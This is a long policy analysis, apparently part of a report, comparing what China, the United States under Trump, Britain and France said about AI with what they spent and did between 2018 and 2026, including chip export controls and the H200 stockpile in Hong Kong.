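Chinese policy is much firmer on chips. In September 2026 the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning body, published a five-year plan for electronics and information technology. CursDeGuvernare reports that the plan aims for an overwhelming advantage over foreign competitors in products including chips and advanced computing, a large increase in compute supply, and over 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) in sector revenue by 2030. Most of that revenue would come from ordinary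 electronics such as phones, cars and batteries.

### How much money China has put in

Estimates of Chinese AI spending range from a few billion dollars a year to hundreds of billions, largely because people are measuring different things.

The central government's research budget is probably the smallest of these. Acharya and Arnold's estimate for 2018, still the most careful, is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion for central and local research spending combined. Spending has surely grown since, though the plans don't show by how much.

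Government venture capital is larger. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising the New York Times in *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* ("Xi Jinping", 2026), reports economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages just under $8 billion a year, the top of Acharya and Arnold's range for such funds in 2018. The flow was almost certainly heavier in the later years, so even the assumptions they called very generous may have led to an underestimate. But most of the period came before ChatGPT, so the total is weak evidence about whether China raced for AGI after 2022.

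In 2025 the government and state banks committed hundreds of billions of dollars more. If the true figure was $300 billion over ten years, that would be $30 billion a year, or about half of what Apollo's 0.4% of GDP would have been for China in 2018, and a smaller share of the equivalent now. If only a third of the money arrived, as with the guidance funds of the 2010s, it would be $10 billion a year. The $300 billion, the ten years and the one-third are all assumptions, and changing any of them would change the result a great deal. Bank loans also have to be repaid, so they cost the state much less than grants of the same size.

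Local governments add their own support, often in kind. In the park that Xi visited, the city of Beijing gives companies free compute worth tens of millions of dollars. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, predicted after the April 2025 Politburo session that local officials would "blindly back local champions" and waste money. If that forecast was right, local spending totals overstate how much useful AI China is getting.

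Companies' own spending can exceed any of these annual figures. In the autumn of 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards with a total list price of over $35 billion. But private money is much scarcer in China than in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Zhipu AI, one of the better-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

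Adding these categories together counts the same money several times. For example, a ministry and a city might each put 10 billion yuan into the city's AI fund, and a state bank might lend the fund another 20 billion. The fund then invests all 40 billion in a company, which spends 30 billion on a data centre. The ministry announces 10 billion, the bank 20 billion, the fund 40 billion and the company 30 billion. These announcements add up to 100 billion yuan, but only 40 billion of new money went in.

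Folha de S.Paulo puts the size of China's AI industry at $171 billion at the end of 2025, with more than 6,000 companies, and Xi said in Shanghai that the "core smart economy industries" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan had set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2030. China appears to have reached that target about five years early, though officials may have widened the definition since 2017. This is one of the clearer cases of a government reaching a stated AI goal, in this case an industrial one.

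### Eighty-five supercomputers

China had 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in 2025, against 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, by Stanford HAI's count. This lead isn't enough to establish a state race, because the count doesn't measure how powerful the machines are. A single large American company could own more compute than dozens of small public centres.

The number also suggests wide access more than concentration. Companies train frontier models on thousands of linked chips, so a national AGI project would need a few giant sites. A government that wants local firms, hospitals and universities to use AI has more reason to spread machines around the country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that Beijing introduced plans to increase the supply of compute and data for small and medium-sized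 firms as well as large ones.

### The case that China is not racing

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the party has always judged AI by what it can do for the party's economic, political and social goals about five years ahead. In his view, AI+ follows the same practical thinking as the policy of six years earlier. The publication Transformer, which interviewed him, adds that centralising compute is necessary for any serious state-led effort at AGI on the Silicon Valley model, and that the government has made no concerted move to do so.

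Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that Chinese developers are racing along "other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". He attributes this to the limits they work under as well as to Beijing's policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that betting everything on a single giant training run would go against China's comparative advantage, because the country has a strong industrial base, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers, but fewer advanced chips and less capital.

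Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of the influential policy advisers in China don't expect AGI soon and doubt that current methods are enough to reach it. They see no sign of a Manhattan-type project and conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies. In *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), Jim VandeHei of Axios similarly describes Chinese officials as focused on domestic use that they can monitor and steer. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two aren't independent evidence.

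### The case that it might be

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the Shanghai conference, and the model alarmed policymakers in Washington. These companies' ambitions are not state policy, but American AGI efforts are also private, and a government could get most of the benefits of a race by quietly helping its companies.

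Xi's statements are consistent with a race for AGI. At Yizhuang he told officials and entrepreneurs that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, and his drive for domestic chips would be the natural first step for a country that wanted AGI and couldn't rely on buying the hardware. According to Enikos, some of the chips on display in the park were for nuclear missiles, so industrial and military technology are hard to separate.

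Centralised compute may also be the wrong test of whether China is pursuing AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI must be embodied. If Beijing agreed, it would pursue AGI through robots, factories and sensors, and its policy would look much like one for AI adoption. The absence of a giant data centre shows that China isn't pursuing AGI in the way OpenAI is, but China could still be pursuing it by another route.

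A secret programme would not appear in the published plans. The New York Times visited the listed address of New Matrix, a company that the US government had cleared to buy Nvidia chips, and found an empty building. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that New Matrix's owners have ties to a private equity firm under American trade restrictions, and that two analysts suspect the company is a front. A hidden state project might look like this from outside, but so does ordinary sanctions evasion, which is much more common.

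### What would tell them apart

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about why China spreads AI widely instead of building the biggest possible model. Sheehan thinks the leadership prefers this approach. A sceptic can answer that China would race if it could, but American controls have kept it short of the best chips since 2022. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when China can get those chips.

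No one has reported that Beijing has ordered the big tech companies to pool their chips for one training programme, which would be the strongest evidence of a race for AGI. Such a project would be hard to hide completely, because Alibaba or ByteDance would have less compute for its own customers and the site would need a great deal of electricity.

Another sign of a race would be a move to keep the models secret. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, including Americans, which a country guarding a decisive lead would be unlikely to allow. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China took Xi's Shanghai speech as a sign that he isn't ready to give up open source, partly because it makes other countries dependent on Chinese technology. There were reports in 2026 that Beijing might restrict access to some models. Even if it does, the motive could be safety or profit,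 so this would be weaker evidence of a race than pooling chips would be.

### The chips in Hong Kong

When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, it created the nearest thing to a natural experiment. The H200 isn't Nvidia's newest chip, but it is better for training AI models than any Chinese chip. If the Chinese government wanted AGI and only American controls had held it back, it should have bought as many H200s as it could.

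Beijing has limited Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia chips. Xi called for self-reliance in chips at the April 2025 study session, which the newsletter Sinocism immediately described as bad news for Nvidia. In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some Nvidia H200s, but each had to state how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be fewer than 200,000. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, says this is less than half of what the companies had requested.

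The first H200 chips were delivered in August. Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong without import approval, according to HeadTopics' *About 600,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips stored in Hong Kong*, apparently a copy of a Reuters report. These numbers come from unnamed sources.

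Prices on the mainland's unofficial market show how badly companies wanted H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times as much as a year before. The chips in Hong Kong would fill 75,000 such servers, worth about $22 billion at the previous year's price of roughly $300,000 each. Someone can still use or resell the chips, so China didn't lose that sum, but its companies went without the computing power in a year when they badly needed it.

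People who think China is racing often cite the black market in chips, which does show strong demand from Chinese companies. Those companies may well have been racing, but their government was slowing them down. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese buyers were paying middlemen triple for chips while a huge stock of legal ones sat across the border, awaiting the Chinese government's permission.

### Independence or bargaining?

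Restricting the chips has drawbacks for China, so we should be able to infer something about Beijing's beliefs from the decision. The most natural reading is that Beijing gave up some speed for independence. If Chinese companies filled their data centres with Nvidia chips, Huawei and other domestic chipmakers would lose customers, and Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that the July purchases were meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while Beijing stayed focused on self-sufficiency.

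The detailed rules fit this reading well. Officials let companies use the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted them to favour domestic processors for inference, the everyday running of finished models. A government protecting an infant industry would ration imports in this way. The rules also show that Beijing cares about training good models, which gives some support to the view that it has frontier ambitions.

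Beijing sacrificed less by keeping foreign chips out of the mainland than the Hong Kong stockpile suggests, because Chinese developers could still train on such chips abroad. Chinese firms rented a great deal of computing power from foreign data centres until 19 November 2026, when an American rule required a licence for significant rentals, as Singh describes in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*.

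The main rival explanation is that Beijing was bargaining. It may have hoped that seeming not to need the chips would win it newer ones or looser controls. Its diplomats did complain about the controls while other officials were blocking imports. In November the foreign ministry called the controls "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. But if Beijing was using the chips to bargain, it would probably have traded them for something. Xi met Trump in September, and two months later the 600,000 chips were still in Hong Kong. The July easing followed a shortage at home, with no obvious American concession in return.

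Independence therefore explains the record better, although the two motives can coexist. The choice counts heavily against the idea that Xi expected AGI within a few years and thought the first country to build it would dominate the others. A leader who believed that would not leave the best available chips in a warehouse, because a year's delay could lose the race. The choice counts much less against a belief that AI will decide the balance of power over decades. Someone who believed that might accept a year's delay to avoid depending on a rival. That concern gained some support in November, when Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed H200s to China.

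The next few months should help show which explanation is right. Keeping the Hong Kong stock out now sets Beijing back more than before, because rented chips abroad have become harder to get. The trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027, according to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. If Beijing lets the chips in as part of a new deal, it was probably bargaining all along. If it lets them in and gets nothing in return, the shortage has become too painful. If it still leaves them in Hong Kong, it wants its own chip industry more than a faster start on the next generation of models.

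## The United States under Trump, 2025–2026

The American chips that piled up in Hong Kong in 2026 were there because the US government had allowed their sale. President Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, let Chinese companies buy better chips than any they had been able to buy legally since the export controls began. At the same time, he was telling audiences that whoever wins in AI wins. The sales and the slogan can be reconciled, but only if "winning" means something different from what Putin meant.

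### From "global dominance" to "whoever wins SI wins"

Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order that cancelled earlier AI directives and made American dominance in AI the official aim, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The administration published its main AI policy statement, America's AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. The plan says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI because the country with the largest AI ecosystem (its chips, models, companies and users) will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

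Winning in AI could mean building the most capable system first, in which case each advanced chip sold to a rival sets the United States back slightly. It could also mean getting most of the world to run on American chips and models, which requires selling them abroad. The Action Plan leans towards the second meaning, although it also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls.

On 13 September 2026 Trump rejected calls from technology executives to slow down AI because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Nine days later he told the United Nations that American documents would start calling AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He made the change official with an executive order on 29 September (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era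 of Super Intelligence*).

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, but Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, including existing chatbots. We therefore can't infer from his claims about SI whether he expects AGI.

Trump reportedly said "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins" at a White House briefing on 20 November. His remarks in Phoenix on 4 December, at the site of a new factory for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, are better documented. In the transcript in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026), he says the United States must remain the superpower of superintelligence "because whoever wins SI wins", and adds that it has a good lead.

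This is close to what Putin said in 2017, except that Trump doesn't say the winner will rule the world. His other remarks are mixed. In a social media post on 3 December, he called chips the most important weapon in the world today, according to *Trump defende CEO da Nvidia e pede fim de investigação*, a report by Brazil's O Liberal. That sounds like the claim that AI is strategically decisive. But two weeks earlier, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he had made AI sound like a general-purpose technology, calling it the greatest technological transformation since the industrial revolution and speaking of prosperity for people around the world, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

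### What the Treasury has paid

Stanford HAI finds that the federal government put about $20.4 billion into AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

Those totals understate the gap, because the public one covers twelve years. It averages $1.7 billion a year, and private investment in 2025 alone was about 168 times that. The public total counts only contracts and grants, so it leaves out secret programmes, tax breaks and the salaries of the government's own researchers, and it can easily miss AI that the Pentagon buys as part of a larger weapon. It also stops just before Trump's second term. But even if the true public figure were five times as high, it would be only $8.5 billion a year, or 3% of the private money. The private figure also probably excludes most of what companies such as Google and Microsoft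 spend on data centres from their own revenue.

The administration's first budget did little to narrow the gap. The administration requested $2.8 billion for federal AI research in fiscal year 2026, about 15% less than Biden's last request. It also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, though AI was one of the few fields that officials meant to protect. Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the foundation about $8.75 billion.

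American AI companies hire people whom universities trained in mathematics, statistics and engineering, so cutting those departments by half is a poor way to prepare for a long contest, even for someone who believes in AI and thinks the foundation wastes money on other subjects. Congress did more than the president to protect the country's research, although he had made grand claims about AI and Congress had not.

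The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, the first time it had given them a separate heading in its budget. Most of that was for drones and uncrewed boats, and their software is only part of the price. Adding all of it to the $2.8 billion for research gives $16.2 billion, though the two may overlap. This is about 12% of the $130 billion the US would spend in 2026 if it matched Apollo's 0.4% of GDP. The figure for 2024 was about 4%, but it didn't include drones in the same way, so much of the apparent tripling may come from what officials chose to count. Military spending is the part of the public total that could rise fastest, and it is also the part outsiders can see least.

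### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. His administration officially compares it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy leads the programme and is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, then train models that can help design experiments and new materials.

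Like Trump's 2019 order on AI, this one could only direct money that Congress had already provided. The department's first announced investments totaled just over $320 million, roughly a quarter of one percent of what the government would have spent in 2025 at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

The Manhattan Project started with $6,000, so a small first payment proves nothing. But Genesis is meant to improve research on energy, medicine, materials and weapons at once, which makes it much more like Carter's energy research than the Manhattan Project.

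### Stargate and other people's money

The largest sum Trump has associated himself with is private money. On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, almost exactly what the Apollo programme's share of GDP would have been in 2025.

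None of that $125 billion was to come from the Treasury. Trump offered help with permits and electricity, and he shared in the publicity. The announcement is very weak evidence of what he believes about AI, because almost any president would welcome a $500 billion investment in his first week.

Trump's larger investment totals need even more caution. In Phoenix he said that "$22.2 trillion" was being invested in the United States. That is more than two-thirds of annual US output, so it can only be a total of promises spread over many years. TSMC's $265 billion in Arizona is more credible because the company already has factories there. Trump credits his tariffs for such projects. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, also credits demand for AI and Biden's CHIPS Act.

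The government has sometimes taken shares in companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants that the Biden administration had already awarded. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reports that Trump has also raised the possibility of taking a stake in Nvidia. State ownership could reflect a belief that chips are vital to national security, but it could equally reflect Trump's interest, as a businessman, in a share of the profits.

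### Permits, power and state laws

Trump moved fast where he could act alone. He signed an order on AI within three days of taking office, and his administration released a plan within about six months and launched a science programme within ten. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws, so that companies would face what it called a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He used an order partly because Congress had refused to block state laws itself. In July 2025 the Senate had removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large spending bill.

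On 3 December 2026, 22 months into his term, Trump signed a law to speed up construction. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act changes how officials review projects under three major environmental laws. Opponents get less time to challenge a project on environmental grounds, fewer of them can sue, and courts have less power to stop construction. Neenan reports that officials expect the act to make $1.5 trillion of energy investment possible. The White House had argued that it would allow more data centres, and Trump presented it as a way to compete with China.

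Easing permit rules costs the Treasury almost nothing, though it burdens other people, including communities that lose a way to block a power plant they don't want. It could still matter more than a subsidy, because even a rich company can't run a data centre without electricity. So a president who thought AI was decisive might well start with permits.

The law itself is poor evidence of that belief, because people could support nearly all of it for reasons unrelated to AI. Trump said in Phoenix that he had been trying to pass it for ten years, since long before ChatGPT, and he didn't mention data centres when he signed it. The law also makes new data centres plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply, which raises their costs to protect household bills.

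Cases where AI conflicted with something else Trump wanted are more informative. In August 2025 his administration ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. A court later let work resume. A government that urgently needed electricity would probably have let the project continue. In September, he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. He evidently put his views on wind power and immigration ahead of AI.

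Trump did sometimes act in line with his claims about AI. In April 2025 he exempted computers and chips from the broadest of his new tariffs, although he also exempted smartphones, so he may have been trying to spare voters higher prices. He also kept promoting data centres after voters in both parties had turned against them in the November 2026 midterm elections, which carried some political risk even though the voting was over. According to KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report, he urged communities to make the companies pay but not to shut them out.

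### What Washington has let Nvidia sell

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers after the 2023 revision of the export controls closed the loophole that had let it sell them earlier chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion of stock and orders. The requirement was tougher than anything Biden's officials had done about that chip, but it lasted only three months.

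| When | Decision | Government's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, stopping sales | None |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | 15% |
| December 2025 | Stronger H200 offered to approved customers | 25% |
| November 2026 | H200 still the limit, with new controls on renting chips abroad | 25% |

The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 on the Commerce Department's processing score. A rule in January 2026 turned Trump's offer into case-by-case licensing and limited shipments to China to half the volume sold in the United States. The government collects its 25% as a tariff, since the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

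Very few of the chips reached China, because China's own import restrictions kept most of them out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His phrase makes it sound as if Chinese companies didn't want the chips.

If the decision to sell the chips was a mistake, the low volumes don't excuse it. US officials couldn't have known in December 2025 that Beijing would turn most of the chips away, and a test of whether they believed their claims about AI has to use what they knew when they acted.

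The government's quarter share of H200 sales is the hardest part to reconcile with the language about weapons. If the chips don't affect who wins, selling them is harmless and the payment is a bonus, but if they do, a quarter of the price is far too little compensation. On $10 billion of sales, the government would collect $2.5 billion, about what it spends in three hours.

At the briefing on 20 November, Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept it getting none. On 29 November he again ruled out sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced line, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Want to Protect Our Geniuses'*. Allowing China only older chips is close to the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan rejected in 2022.

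### The argument for selling

The administration has a serious argument that selling chips to China is part of winning the AI race. Chinese developers who work on Nvidia's chips write their software for Nvidia's tools and become reluctant to switch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted them "addicted" to American technology. Each Nvidia chip they buy also takes a sale from Huawei, leaving it with less money and fewer customers to help it improve, while Nvidia gains more of both. Trump said in November 2026 that if America doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves."

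The usual objection to selling Nvidia's H200s to China is that China will make its own chips anyway. Its drive to replace foreign chips was well under way before the first American controls. On this view, Chinese labs would use the H200s to train better models today and drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei's chips were good enough. The United States would have accepted a certain loss in exchange for an uncertain and temporary hold over its customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that many members of Congress think the controls are already too weak. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for sales to China, have officials track chips after export, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

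China's response supports part of each side's case. By turning away chips that its companies badly wanted, Beijing acted as if Lutnick was right that buying them would hold back Chinese chipmakers. But the response also shows why his plan doesn't work very well. The people he hoped to make dependent don't decide what China imports. The government does, and if it recognizes the plan's aim, it can refuse the chips or take just enough to get through a shortage.

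Whether to sell chips to China depends more on how quickly AI will become powerful than on anything about Huawei. A government that expects AGI in two or three years should care most about who has computing power now, and should refuse to sell. If it instead expects AI to spread through the economy over twenty years, it should care about whose chips the world gets used to, and might well sell. The administration's policy makes far more sense if it expects the slower timeline.

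### Closing the rental loophole

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they couldn't buy, a gap that Biden's officials had noticed in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, 37 months later.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million on the bureau's processing score, added up across linked data centres. An A100, the chip the 2022 controls were designed around, scores 4,992, so the limit equals about 2,400 A100s or a smaller number of newer chips. Companies now train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much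 smaller projects.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia switches from serving local firms to renting the same machines to a large Chinese company, it may need American permission. Sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing. The bureau also formally scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It had already said it wouldn't enforce that rule.

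This is the best evidence that the administration wants to limit China's frontier models as well as sell to the companies that build them. It costs Nvidia and its customers business. Officials released it during a fragile trade truce, on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. A government that cared only about trade would not have released it then.

The process behind the rule was less impressive. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets that phrase as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

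The split had become public the week before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent then said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that the investigation had begun in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

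Tang reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that he understood both sides. If that is what happened, good relations with Beijing took priority over enforcing the chip controls until a scandal made the delay embarrassing. The administration might have issued the same rule without the scandal, but it had had almost two years to do so, and the House had already passed a bill for the same purpose.

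### Nvidia and the stock market

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. The company said its board had heard from senior government officials and was confident his return posed no risk to national security. Trump said he had played an important role in persuading the board. He argued that America leads China because of Nvidia and that everything at Nvidia depends on Huang.

Trump gave another reason in his post of 3 December, the day Huang testified to the Senate. He wrote that the country had come close to a market collapse a few weeks earlier and that the fall of Nvidia alone would have been disastrous. He said he refused to follow the path of Herbert Hoover, who was president when the Great Depression began.

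Worry that AI shares are holding up the economy may explain much of Trump's conduct. A president with that worry will promote data centres, oppose rules that might frighten investors, help Nvidia find customers abroad and protect its chief executive, whether or not he thinks AI decides who holds power in the world. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), a report from the agency AFP, gives both outpacing China and fuelling the American economy as motives for his stance. For most of 2025 and 2026, the two motives supported the same policies. They conflicted over chip sales to China, where Trump usually put the commercial motive first.

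### Brakes and guardrails

In September 2026, just after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, Trump seemed to rule out any restraint. He told reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never materialise, and on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." But eight weeks later he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails".

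The change was smaller than it sounds, because in the same remarks on 13 September he had accepted that authorities "can put guardrails" on new technologies. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's foreign ministry described a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November (Yadav, *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'*).

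On 29 September Trump and the leading American AI companies signed an accord on safety. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee to supervise the work. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making it law.

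In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead in AI, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?"), a 2026 Czech report from iDNES.cz. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw AI partly as a security matter. However, governments also often announce coordination when they have no new money to offer.

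On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that might control SI or hold it back. The next day, he announced the joint guardrails with Xi. These positions don't strictly conflict, because a deal between the two leading powers isn't a world regulator. Such a deal may even suit a president who wants no one else to have a say. According to KDLG, Trump didn't say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

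Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is much broader but also vaguer, since "major" and "involved" can be read in many ways. It doesn't require either country to give up weapons or submit to inspection. Bessent said that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

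Trump's threats to American companies may matter more. At the same briefing, he said that he would not let them build data centres outside the United States. Two months earlier, he had joked that Xi would gladly take every data centre that Americans didn't want. By the time of the briefing, OpenAI had extended Stargate through partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, Britain, India, Norway and elsewhere. An actual ban would please those who see computing power as a weapon to keep at home, but it would defeat the Action Plan's strategy for dominance, which is to have other countries build on American technology.

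On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines they agreed. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have its board committee meet by then to review its compliance. These deadlines modestly tie the companies' hands, because a company that misses a published deadline will at least look bad. The government has promised much less. In Phoenix the following day, Trump said that super intelligence "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". A few minutes later, he told the crowd that whoever wins it wins.

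## Pledges by Britain, France, the EU, India and the Gulf states, and what was paid, 2018–2026

Leaders in Britain, France, the European Union, India and the Gulf states have mostly claimed that AI is dangerous, that relying on foreigners for it is risky, or that it will make their people richer. None of these powers has much chance of overtaking both the United States and China, so their leaders have less reason to claim that "whoever wins SI wins".

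In Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, and two days later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for Europe. Most of this money was to come from sources other than the French government and the EU. When governments promised their own money, budgets and audits show that they often paid it slowly or not at all.

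### Britain

As British prime minister, Rishi Sunak stressed the dangers of AI more than any other leader of a large country. In October 2023 he said AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models, and a week later hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million earlier that year.

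That is a tiny amount for a possible threat to humanity, but testing models costs far less than building them, and the government set up the institute within months. There is little sign that Sunak gave anything up. He said Britain wouldn't rush to regulate a technology it didn't yet understand, so the institute depended on companies agreeing to share their models. Waiting a year or two for that reason is reasonable, but odd for somebody who thinks the danger may be close.

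Sunak's government also promised to build an £800 million exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, which could do a billion billion calculations a second. In August 2024, a month after Labour won the election, Keir Starmer's government shelved it, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of computers for researchers. Ministers said the previous government had announced the £1.3 billion without budgeting for it.

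In January 2025 Starmer promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. That requires growth of about 82% a year for five years, which is fast for a public programme, though it starts from a small base. In June the government's spending review provided up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer, restoring most of its funding after ten months. The Treasury seems to have treated the project as ordinary infrastructure that could be postponed when money was short.

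Britain's interest in international agreements on AI also faded. According to Stanford HAI, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI in February 2025, which 60 countries endorsed. The declaration had little to do with Sunak's worst fears, so Britain's refusal doesn't show that it had stopped worrying about them.

### France's public plans

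When Macron announced France's first AI strategy in March 2018, he said France could either take part in the disruption AI would cause or be subjected to it. This claim is about jobs and independence, and is much weaker than Putin's.

France's record is unusually easy to check because its national audit office, the Cour des comptes, has tracked the spending. *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), the office's report, finds that the state planned to spend €1,527 million in the strategy's first phase (2018–2022) and committed €1,272 million, or 83%. Committed money has been signed over to a project, but the project may not receive it until years later.

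Ministries redirected most of this money from existing programmes, which let the government announce the strategy and start it quickly without creating new schemes. Politicians quoted different figures from one announcement to the next, and officials kept such poor records that they had great difficulty reconstructing the totals for the auditors.

Within the 83%, the split between purposes also differed greatly from the plan. AI research received €588 million instead of the planned €445 million, while support for business received €114 million instead of €390 million. The state had planned €128 million for teaching AI below doctoral level but committed none of it.

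The second phase went worse. In November 2021 the government announced €1.5 billion of state money, mainly to spread AI through the economy. It budgeted €1.055 billion, about 30% less. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid €289 million.

| Measure of delivery, second phase | Share |
|---|---|
| Budgeted ÷ announced | 70% |
| Committed ÷ announced | 55% |
| Paid ÷ committed (the auditors' figure) | 35% |
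| Paid ÷ announced | 19% |

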